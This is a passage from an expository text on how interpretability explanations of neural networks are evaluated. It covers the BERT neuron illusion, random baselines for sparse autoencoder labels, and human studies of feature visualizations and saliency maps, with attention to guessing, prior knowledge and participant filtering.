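In the dog example, the unit responds to something people can name, and the label is merely too broad. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a more serious problem. People can see a convincing pattern in a neuron's strongest examples even when the neuron doesn't encode that pattern at all.

BERT is a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers in its final layer. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

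Neuron 221 illustrates the problem. In the Quora collection, the sentences that activated it most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash among others. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking something out, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who saw only the Quora questions might have labelled the neuron "song meanings", and raters shown the same questions would have agreed.

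To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. Some sets were the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some were the ten that most activated a random direction (a randomly weighted mix of all 768 neurons), and the rest were ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

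| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns annotators found in the top-activating sets were also stronger, covering an average of nearly seven of the ten sentences for both neurons and random directions, compared with five for random sentences. But the patterns depended on which collection the text came from, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

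### Why any direction can seem meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. When the researchers treated each sentence's 768 numbers as coordinates, the four collections formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from. The strongest sentences for a neuron therefore come from a different region in each collection.

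Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. By analogy, the ten most north-westerly houses in a country may all be in one fishing village, but "north-west" doesn't mean "fishing". In another country, they may be in a ski resort. The houses furthest in any other direction would also resemble their neighbours.

To test this explanation, the researchers measured how closely the top sentences' distances from each other matched their distances from their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The match was closer for sets in which annotators had found a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for sets in which they hadn't (0.010). Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. In the Quora collection, the most remote 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the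 researchers removed the most remote 10% of sentences, so outliers can't fully explain it.

The third cause is that annotators see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, or 52%. Requiring both annotators to find one reduced this to 14%, so a study with a single annotator per set would have had many more false alarms. But annotator error can't explain the gap between 14% for random sets and about 80% for the top-activating sets.

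### From seeing a pattern to claiming a meaning

How strongly a pattern in a neuron's top sentences suggests that the neuron encodes it depends on how often people would see a pattern even if the neuron didn't encode one. If random sentences were the right comparison, the evidence would be strong. Suppose a researcher starts out 50% confident that the neuron encodes a concept, and that neurons encoding a concept always produce a visible pattern. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, seeing a pattern raises the researcher's confidence to 1/(1 + 0.14), or about 88%.

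But the top ten sentences for any direction are selected the same way, so the better comparison is with random directions, which produced patterns 82% of the time. The same calculation now gives 1/(1 + 0.82), or about 55%, hardly more than the 50% the researcher started with.

The samples are small, so the true rate for neurons could be about 20 percentage points above or below the rate for random directions. Random directions may also carry some meaning, if BERT stores concepts along directions that don't line up with single neurons. In that case, the true false-alarm rate would be below 82%. However, a pattern that reflects a stable meaning should still appear when the text changes, and the neurons' patterns often didn't.

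BERT's neurons still carry some stable information, but looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each neuron's full activation range into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection, word frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

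The researchers recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. This would have exposed the "song meanings" label for neuron 221, but it might not expose the "dog" label, because golden retrievers could also be the top-activating images in a second set of photographs, while other dogs leave the unit inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore attributes part of the illusion to using only top-activating inputs, whichever dataset they come from.

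### Random baselines for newer features

Labels for sparse autoencoder features predict activation better than labels for random directions when the test covers the whole activation range. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had one language model write labels and another use them to predict whether a text would activate the feature. They tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Median accuracy was 74% for a trained autoencoder with 131,000 features and 54% for one with random weights. For ordinary neurons in the same model, it was between 57% and 59%.

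Another random baseline replaces the trained language model with one that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, automatically written labels scored about as well for these features as for features from trained models. This is probably because even a random network preserves information about which words are in the text, and a feature that activates on one word is easy to label. Such labels may be accurate without describing anything the model has learned.

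*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports a similar result for labels. Features from a trained model scored only slightly higher than those from a random one. The trained model's features did much better on most of the other tests, so labels seem to be an especially weak way to tell the two apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature people can describe well may not be one the network uses.

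### Features that miss matching texts

If a sparse autoencoder feature is labeled "harmful requests" but doesn't activate on many harmful requests, the label may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable, activating on some requests but not on others that look just like them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for unreliable features without using labels. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

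For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short texts that activate it, including ten that activate it most strongly. A language model then wrote ten new texts of the same kind, and the feature's sensitivity score is the share of these that activate it. Adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the model's instructions made the new texts less likely to activate it. The researchers believe the descriptions were sometimes too general, as the "dog" label was.

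The main analysis covered 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for automated interpretability. Of those 1,347, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 activated on no more than a fifth. Tian and colleagues say that many features have poor sensitivity, but 94% of these high-scoring features activated on most of the new texts.

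The true share of unreliable features could be higher or lower, because the researchers excluded nearly four-fifths of the 10,000 features they began with. They dropped those that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples and those that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the text. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million.

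A feature might get a low score because the language model wrote bad texts. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated, and none of the 16 texts written for other features as more than weakly related.

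So bad texts mostly didn't cause the failures, at least for the easily labelled features in this check. But with only 24 real examples for comparison, the generated texts could be noticeably worse without the difference showing up in the results. One of the researchers also helped with the annotation, although the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

One known cause of low sensitivity is that a more specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a general mathematics feature may not activate on an algebra problem because an algebra feature activates instead. Someone who sees only the mathematics feature's top examples could not tell that it misses such problems.

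A feature can fail to activate without being defective. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests whether features stay active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning, and cautions that some features may encode the wording itself. Such a feature should stop activating after a rewrite, and if its label describes only the meaning, the label is wrong.

High sensitivity doesn't show that a label is right, either. If a generator were given 15 images of golden retrievers, it would produce more golden retrievers. The unit from the dog example would activate on all of them and get a perfect score, but the label "dog" would still be wrong. To test the label, researchers have to generate or collect new images from the label itself.

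### When the strongest examples are enough

Using only top-activating examples saves raters work. In the dog example, they need to look at 50 images to measure recall, but at all 10,000 to calculate the correlation exactly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives this extra work as a main reason crowdsourced studies measure only recall.

Top examples also suit units that activate rarely and for only one thing, as researchers hope sparse autoencoder features will. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore think labelling methods based on top examples might do better on such features than they did on ordinary neurons.

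Paulo and colleagues give an example of each outcome. For one feature, the label based on the top examples described food, often leftovers, and was 89% accurate over the whole activation range. The label based on examples from the whole range was a vague remark about prepositions and articles, and was 54% accurate. For another feature, the top examples suggested the concept of a buffer, but the feature also activated on "buff" and on the name "Buffy". The label from the top examples was 74% accurate, and the label from the whole range was 93% accurate. Over more than 500 features, median accuracy was 72% for labels from top examples and 74% for labels from the whole range, so the choice of examples made little difference on average.

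This defence supports writing labels from top examples, but not approving them that way. The golden retriever unit activates rarely and for one thing, so top examples ought to work best for units like it. A careful observer could look at ten golden retrievers and write "golden retriever", but raters who see the same ten images have no grounds for rejecting "dog". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise calls top-activating examples the simplest method of explaining what activates a unit, but warns against relying on them alone.

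A researcher can reject the label "dog" with little work. If they pick 20 of the 600 dog images at random, they should expect fewer than two to activate the unit. If the collection has no labels that identify dogs, an image generator can supply dog images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests combining a precision score from generated images with a recall score from human raters.

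## What participants can guess without the explanation

Even when researchers draw test items from a unit's whole activation range, participants may be able to answer them from what they already know, without the explanation. They can tell a friendly film review from a hostile one, and they expect an image classifier to respond more to the bird in a photograph than to the sky behind it. When that knowledge leads them to the right answer, they score well whether or not they learned anything from the explanation.

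For many forced choices, 50% is the wrong baseline. If a model labels 90% of film reviews correctly, someone who labels every review correctly without an explanation will match the model 90% of the time. If people who study an explanation score 92%, they have gained two points from it, although their score is 42 points above chance.

The guessing formula from the daisy trial has to change accordingly. Let *g* be the share of correct answers that people give without the explanation, and *k* the share of trials on which the explanation gives them the answer. Then

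*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

When *g* is 0.5, the new formula is the same as the earlier one, and a score of 92% gives a *k* of 84%. When *g* is 0.9, the same score gives a *k* of 20%. These estimates are rough because the new formula assumes that the explanation is as likely to help on trials people would have got right without it as on the others.

### Which patch matters more

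Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give the clearest measurement of *g* for units in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (a CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the usual type of image classifier). Two years before the study of 767 units, they asked whether feature visualizations show people what causes a unit to activate. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the unit's activation changes when part of a picture is removed.

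For each trial, the researchers took one of the 20 photographs, out of about 600,000, that most activated a unit, and made two copies of it. They covered part of each copy with a plain square whose sides were 40% as long as the picture's. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If the unit responded to dogs' heads, for example, they should choose the copy in which the head was visible.

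The experiment covered 18 randomly chosen units from GoogLeNet, the network that Borowski and colleagues had used. In all, 323 crowd workers took part, with 50 in each of the five conditions of the main test. Four of the groups saw nine reference images:

- feature visualizations
- top-activating photographs
- five such photographs and four feature visualizations
- top-activating photographs, blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the unit

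The fifth group saw no references at all and had to choose by looking at the two covered copies.

Participants without references were right 60% of the time (± 3 percentage points, or two standard errors). Those with feature visualizations scored 67% (± 4), and the other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. All four groups with references did significantly better than the group without them, but didn't differ significantly from each other. Feature visualizations therefore had no measurable advantage over ordinary photographs, even though their strength is supposed to be isolating what causes a unit to respond.

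Participants who saw feature visualizations scored 17 points above chance, but people with no explanation scored 10 points above it. The explanation therefore accounts for only seven points, or about two-fifths of the apparent success. With *g* at 0.5, the formula gives an estimate that participants knew the answer on 34% of trials. With *g* at 0.6, the score without an explanation, it gives an estimate that the explanation provided the answer on about 18%. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the seven-point gain could be anywhere from about two to 12 points, which corresponds to between 5% and 30% of trials.

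Even the seven-point lead may overstate how much the references helped, because the participants who had them were better practised and more strictly selected. They had to repeat their practice trials until they got a whole block right, and the researchers excluded those who needed too many attempts. Participants without references didn't have to meet this requirement. They also earned $0.70 instead of $1.95, because the researchers expected their version to take less time.

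The task may limit how much a good explanation can help. A large square often covers more than the feature that matters, and the two squares in a trial can overlap. Two of the researchers who had designed the experiment scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers. Seven points is a fair estimate of how much the references helped on this task, but people may have learned things from them that the task couldn't measure.

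### Four strategies that ignore the references

To find out how people could score 60% without references, Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple strategies on the same trials:

- **Centre:** Objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, so choose the copy whose square is further from the middle.
- **Main object:** Choose the copy whose square hides less of the most prominent object. Three of the researchers judged this by eye.
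- **Variance:** A patch of plain blue sky is unlikely to matter, so choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform area.
- **Saliency:** Choose the copy whose square hides the area people are less likely to look at, according to a program that predicts where people look.

The main-object and variance strategies did best, at 63% each. The centre and saliency strategies scored lower.

The variance strategy uses only pixel values, with no information about the network or what the photograph shows. Yet it scored higher than the participants without references and only four points lower than those with feature visualizations. The main-object strategy might have done better if every photograph had a main object. On 58 of the 180 trials, the researchers' judgements didn't determine an answer, so the analysis used random choices. When the researchers combined their three judgements by majority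 vote instead of averaging their scores, the main-object strategy reached 70%, higher than the crowd workers' average in any condition.

These strategies work because the network learned to recognise objects, so many of its units respond to parts of objects and few respond to empty background. Participants who assume this are right about image classifiers in general, but they believed it before the experiment and would apply it equally to every unit.

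It is harder to tell which strategy participants used. Of the three strategies the researchers could compare with participants' choices trial by trial, the saliency strategy matched the choices most often and the centre strategy least often. But the network also tends to respond to the parts of a picture that catch the eye, so participants who understood a unit perfectly would often match the saliency strategy too.

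### Image tasks that people can solve by looking

Participants have even more information to guess from when the explanation concerns a classifier's decision, because they can see what the image shows. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tried to stop this from inflating the scores. Their 1,150 participants studied images with a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new images. While studying, most also saw saliency maps made by one of six methods. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching areas and has no access to the model.

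The researchers used three pairs of categories. For huskies and wolves, they trained a model that relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. They also used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard classifier often confuses. For the huskies and wolves and for the foxes, half of the images were ones the model got wrong, so someone who named the correct animal every time would score only 50%.

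Each participant went through three rounds of five study images and seven test images, with no maps during the tests. Averaged over the three rounds, the scores were as follows:

| Images | No maps | Maps unrelated to the model | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Participants without maps scored well above 50% on all three pairs, even where naming the animal didn't help. They could learn from the model's predictions on the study images, which they had already seen. Someone who sees a husky on snow labelled "wolf" can notice the snow without a map. On the leaves, where few participants are likely to have known the plant families, the group without maps reached 79% in the last round. A no-explanation group therefore corrects for both what people knew beforehand and what they learned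 from examples that every group saw.

Colin and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by dividing participants' score with the explanation by their score without it. The best method gets 1.34 for huskies and wolves and 1.13 for leaves. The ratio makes the leaves result look weaker than it is, because a higher baseline leaves less room to improve. A perfect score would have given 1.62 for the huskies but only 1.33 for the leaves. By the formula above, the maps supplied the answer on about 54% of trials with huskies and 40% with leaves. For the foxes, no method beat the baseline. Colin and colleagues suspect that a map showing where to look helps little when the important parts of the two animals look so alike.

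In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs, each with a classifier's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was right. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three example photographs. Participants could therefore answer by comparing the photograph with the examples and ignore anything else on the screen.

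On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label with at least 55% confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw saliency maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. Half of the eight-point improvement over the rule therefore came without any saliency map. When the researchers counted all the test images, including hard ones and ones altered to fool the classifier, the maps added almost nothing. The group without them averaged 72.4%, and the groups with them 72.1% to 73.9%.

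One of these maps came from a program that outlines the main object in a picture without consulting the classifier, and it did about as well as the maps meant to explain the classifier. Participants also often judged labels correctly when the map had missed the object. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign that participants could solve the task by visual recognition alone, and they make a similar complaint about the image tasks that Colin and colleagues used. The complaint fits the study by Nguyen and colleagues better, because its participants had to judge whether the label was true, which they could do by looking at the picture.

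In the ImageNet experiment, participants scored an average of 76.1% with the most helpful explanation, which showed them three more photographs from the category that the classifier had named. These were the photographs that the classifier represented most similarly to the test image. If the label is "lorikeet", the photographs show the distinctive blue and orange pattern of lorikeets, and a participant can see that the bird in the test image lacks it. The participant can learn what lorikeets look like in this way without learning anything about the classifier.

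### When participants know less

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 120 dog breeds. The simple confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time on ordinary photographs. People did worse than the rule both with confidence scores alone and with saliency maps, scoring as low as 76.5% in one condition. The researchers attribute this to most people knowing everyday objects well but not being dog experts.

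The study's own data on familiarity support this only weakly. Before each trial, participants said whether they knew the category. They said they did on 79% of the ImageNet trials, and were 0.5 to 6.4 points more accurate on those than on the rest, depending on the type of explanation. They said they knew the breed on 43% of the dog trials, but this made almost no difference to their accuracy. Perhaps people who recognise a breed's name still can't tell it from a similar one, or perhaps the definitions and example photographs made up for what people didn't know. Either way, asking "Do you know this?" was a poor way to measure how much prior knowledge contributed.

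*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two domains more directly. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each participant made 32 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction, with either one of four types of explanation or none.

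*Are Explanations Helpful?* judges explanations by whether they improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and lead them to trust it when they should. For the forest task, many explanations did none of these. For the reoffending task, the most successful type showed how much each fact about the defendant had pushed the prediction up or down. Explanations of what would have to be different for the prediction to change didn't seem to help people decide when to trust the model.

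Explanations seem to have helped more in the familiar domain. If familiarity only allowed people to guess, explanations should have helped less there, because people had less need of them. The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks also differ in their data and models, and feeling knowledgeable about reoffending isn't the same as being good at predicting it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers should simply get rid of prior knowledge.

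### Why prior knowledge is more than noise

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue formally that some uses of explanations require prior knowledge. They distinguish between understanding the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. They use "intuition" to mean whatever a person already knows or believes about the subject, true or false, and ask what an explanation can teach someone who has none.

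Their first theorem covers people who can't see the model's answer. An explanation is computed from the model, so it carries information about how the model works and can help people predict the model's output even if they know nothing about the subject.

The second theorem covers people who can see the model's answer and want to know whether it is right. Its proof has three steps:

1. The explanation is computed from the model and the input, so it contains no information about the true answer beyond what the model already has.
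2. By assumption, the answer the model gives is the best it can produce from that information.
3. Someone with no knowledge of the subject therefore can't use the explanation to improve on the model's answer, and does best to accept it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort news articles by topic but understands no human language. A model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates that string of symbols with that label, and will predict the model's labels better next time. But it can't judge whether "basketball" is a good reason to call an article sports, so it can't tell when the model is wrong.

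Someone who sees that a model called a hotel review fake because it contains the word "Chicago" may think that a city's name is irrelevant and distrust the prediction. The explanation is useful only because the reader has an opinion about what should matter, and that opinion may be wrong. In the dataset behind this example, "Chicago" was a clue, partly because people who invent a review tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood.

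The theorem assumes that the explanation comes from the model alone. The extra photographs of lorikeets don't meet this assumption, because they come from a labelled collection and so carry information about what lorikeets really look like. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend adding outside information to explanations, such as how often the model has been right when "Chicago" was an important word.

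They also ran an experiment with 242 people, although they note that it doesn't test the theorems directly. Participants saw a person's age and education, an AI's prediction of whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and an explanation naming the more important of the two facts. They then judged for themselves whether the person earned that much. The predictions and explanations were invented. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names. Half of the predictions contradicted most people's expectations, such as a low income for a young person with a master's degree, and participants could object to them only if they knew what the facts were.

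Among the people who saw the real names, 70 believed that education mattered more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction matched these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation named education and 83.6% if it named age. When the prediction contradicted their beliefs, they agreed at most 25% of the time. Their existing beliefs about income thus affected their answers far more than the explanation did.

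How researchers should treat prior knowledge therefore depends on what the test is for. If they want to know whether an explanation taught people how a model behaves, they should subtract the effect of any knowledge that lets people predict the model's output without the explanation, or design the test so that such knowledge doesn't help. If they want to know whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes, they should keep that knowledge, because it is part of what makes the explanation work. Researchers who remove it will tend to find that explanations are useless, as the second theorem predicts.

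MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts diagnosed skin diseases more accurately with AI help, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong. Incorrect assistance didn't mislead clinicians.

### Ways of separating guessing from learning

The most direct remedy is to have a second group do the same task without the explanation. The main drawback is that this takes many more participants. Zimmermann and colleagues found a gap of 17 points between their participants and chance, but only seven between the groups with and without references. The number of people needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the smaller gap requires about six times as many people ((17/7)² ≈ 5.9), in addition to the second group. That group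 also needs the same practice, screening and pay, or the comparison will be unfair in the way described above.

Researchers can also choose items on which guessing fails. Colin and colleagues did this by choosing items so that the model was wrong on half of them, and Zimmermann and colleagues could have kept only photographs in which the unit responds to something other than the main object. Simple strategies like theirs can find such items with little effort, since most need no participants. But the resulting items are unrepresentative. A model that is usually right will look unreliable to people who see it fail half the time, and they may treat its explanations with more suspicion than real users would.

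Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design gives each participant their own baseline and so needs fewer people, but Colin and colleagues object that it leaves practice effects in the result. Wang and Yin avoided some of these effects by collecting a first answer on every item and giving a control group the model's prediction without an explanation. But people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

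A more radical solution is to invent a domain in which nobody has prior knowledge. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage and colleagues (2019) asked people to work with rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants could not rely on what they already knew, so they had to read the rules. Synthetic data can serve the same purpose. Baer and colleagues used artificial time series to rule out both domain knowledge and visual intuition.

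Hiding the names of real categories is easier but less reliable. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models standing in for participants often answer without using the explanations too. They also found that once the names are hidden, the explanations that score highest are those that merely reveal the names.

The biggest drawback of an unfamiliar domain is that it may not resemble the situations in which people will use the explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gives the example of a radiologist, who knows where to look on an X-ray, and argues that earlier research overlooked the role of such intuition. A participant reading about aliens has no equivalent knowledge. The invented domain could make an explanation look worse than it is, because participants can't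 notice when the model relies on something absurd. It could also make the explanation look better, because participants who have nothing else to rely on will study it more closely than a busy radiologist would.

Researchers can measure this difference by running the same test in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain that are otherwise as similar as possible. Ford and Keane (2022) did this with a classifier of handwritten digits, comparing how people understood its explanations for the numerals that English speakers use and for those of Kannada, a language of southern India. Two sets of numerals have much more in common than criminal records and forests do, so a difference in the results is easier to attribute to familiarity. Few domains that matter in practice have an unfamiliar counterpart this similar.

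## Who takes part and how their answers are filtered

A test of an explanation relies on participants who read the instructions, try to answer correctly and resemble the people who will use the explanation. Careless answers usually lower scores, although answers from a language model can raise them. Participants who differ from the intended users can raise or lower scores. Filters that admit only people who can already do the task raise scores.

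### Careless raters and rare concepts

In a forced choice between two options, careless answers pull the average towards 50%. If 20% of participants click at random and the rest score 80%, the average is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%.

Mistakes do far more damage when raters are looking for something rare. Oikarinen and colleagues, who had crowd workers mark which images fitted a neuron's label, also measured the workers' error rate. They took five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", had nine workers judge each of 300 images, and compared the answers with ImageNet's labels. The error rate was 13%.

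The workers were experienced, each with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. But they earned five cents for each page of 15 images and spent about one second on each image. Some of the errors may also come from ImageNet's labels, because each photograph has only one label even when other things are visible.

Suppose a concept appears in 1% of 10,000 images and one worker with a 13% error rate judges them all. The worker correctly flags 87 of the 100 images that contain the concept but also flags 1,287 of the 9,900 that don't, so about 94% of the flags are wrong. If three workers judge each image and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 4.6%, but 83% of the flags are still wrong.

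The table extends this calculation to more workers. Its last column gives the correlation that a perfect label would get, one that fits every image that activates the unit and no others.

| Workers per image | Flagged images that are wrong | Correlation for a perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.59 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.88 |

These figures assume that workers' errors are independent and equally common on both kinds of image. But several workers may mistake the same newt for a lizard, and adding more workers won't correct that.

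Such errors hardly lower recall. If the same worker judged only the images that activate the unit, the perfect label would still score 87%. Studies that show raters only top-activating examples can therefore get fairly high scores even with careless raters, while studies that measure correlation need much more accurate answers.

### Getting more out of each rating

Having three workers judge all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set for a single label would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways.

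The first is importance sampling. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 90 images will usually contain no examples of it. The researchers favoured images that activated the neuron strongly and that seemed to contain the concept according to SigLIP, an AI model that estimates how well a text fits an image. To correct for this, they gave an image that was 20 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample one-twentieth of the weight. Importance sampling gave the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

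The second is Bayesian pooling, which turns the workers' answers into a probability that the concept is present. With a 13% error rate, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount:

odds after rating = odds before rating × 6.7^(yes − no)

If the concept appears in 1% of images, one "yes" raises the probability that an image contains it to only 6%, and two raise it to 31%. Under a majority vote, two "yes" answers out of two would count as certain. The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability. If that estimate is 50%, two "yes" answers raise it to 98%. This version needed about a fifth as many ratings as simpler methods.

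Testing each label with 90 images and two workers per image cost $0.72, so the full study of 1,000 labels cost $720. The researchers estimate that an equally accurate study without the two methods would have cost $108,000.

Starting from SigLIP's estimates adds an AI model's output to what is supposed to be a human test. All ten of the study's average correlations (five labelling methods on two models) were higher with SigLIP's estimates than with a flat starting probability of 1%. Some of this increase probably comes from correcting errors. On the five neurons with known concepts, the estimated correlations were off by about 12% on average with SigLIP's estimates and 16% without them. But those concepts were ImageNet categories, which SigLIP probably recognises well.

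The labelling method that won the comparison also used SigLIP to write its labels, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But it also came first with the flat starting probability, so its win doesn't depend on the pooling.

### Answers from a language model

Programs that click at random and careless participants both lower the score, but workers who pass the questions to a language model may raise it.

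Chiaburu and colleagues gave Gemma, a language model from Google, the same prediction task as their 16 human participants, but with written captions instead of the photographs. Gemma's scores correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for the branches feature and 0.88 for the water feature, while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. If a quarter of the answers about water had secretly come from Gemma, the "human" average would have risen from 0.63 to about 0.69.

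The usual quality checks are poorly suited to catching participants who use a language model to answer. They look for people who rush, click the same button repeatedly or miss an obvious answer, and a capable model needn't do any of these. Checking written answers could even make the problem worse. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded people who gave vague descriptions such as "an object part", but a language model will usually produce a specific description and so pass the check.

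Researchers can prevent most of this by testing people in a laboratory, but then they get far fewer participants. Borowski and colleagues tested 33 people in a laboratory across two experiments, while the later online study of nine image models had more than 1,900 participants.

### How much the filters remove

In that online study, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 trials and rejected 57,310 of them (43%). They rejected 10,570 of these only because the worker had already taken part, which the study was meant to prevent but technical problems allowed. Excluding these trials probably keeps scores down, since people may improve with practice.

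The other rules aimed at carelessness or at failure to grasp the task. The team rejected workers who

- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- finished the whole task in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500
- chose the image in the same position on more than 90% of trials
- got more than one of the five catch trials wrong
- needed too many attempts to get the practice trials right (the paper's main text sets the limit at two attempts and its appendix at three).

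These rules removed 38% of the data, not counting trials rejected only for repeat participation. The paper doesn't report how accurate the rejected answers were. If they were pure guesses, including them would have lowered a score of 80% to about 69%, assuming the rules removed the same share of trials in each condition. If they were as accurate as the accepted ones, the score wouldn't have changed. The team published the rejected answers along with the rest, so other researchers can check their accuracy.

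Removing guesses seems right if they came from people who weren't trying, but it is harder to justify if those people tried and couldn't see what the reference images had in common, because the test is supposed to count those cases as failures. You can't tell from an answer alone whether the person was trying.

### Admitting only people who pass the practice trials

The practice rule is the filter most likely to remove people who were trying, and this can raise the average score. For example, a study might have 100 participants who all make an honest effort. On any trial, 60 of them have an 85% chance of being right and the other 40 have a 60% chance, so their average score would be 75% if everyone took the test. To take it, each person must get five practice trials right in a row, and has three attempts to do so.

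The chance of getting five right in a row is 0.85⁵, or 44%, for the stronger participants and 0.6⁵, or 8%, for the weaker ones. With three attempts, these chances rise to 83% and 22%. About 50 of the stronger participants and nine of the weaker ones pass, and together they average 81%. The screening has raised the average score by six points without improving anyone's understanding.

Zimmermann and colleagues used hand-picked practice trials, which may have been easier than the real ones. If so, fewer honest participants would have failed, and the effect would be smaller. The rule also works well at excluding people who guess, since someone who flips a coin has only about a 9% chance of passing in three attempts.

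The team also had good reasons to require practice. Its instructions avoided technical terms and didn't suggest a strategy, so people had to learn the task by doing it. The study's main purpose was to compare image models, and a rule applied equally to every model shouldn't favour any of them. But a score of 80% then covers only people who can pass the practice trials, and it would probably be lower if everyone who tried were included.

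The rule could distort the comparison between photographs and feature visualizations, because participants practised with the same kind of reference they would see in the test. If feature visualizations made the practice harder, the rule would have removed more of the weaker participants from that group. The remaining participants would then be unusually good, so the real advantage of photographs would be larger than the study found.

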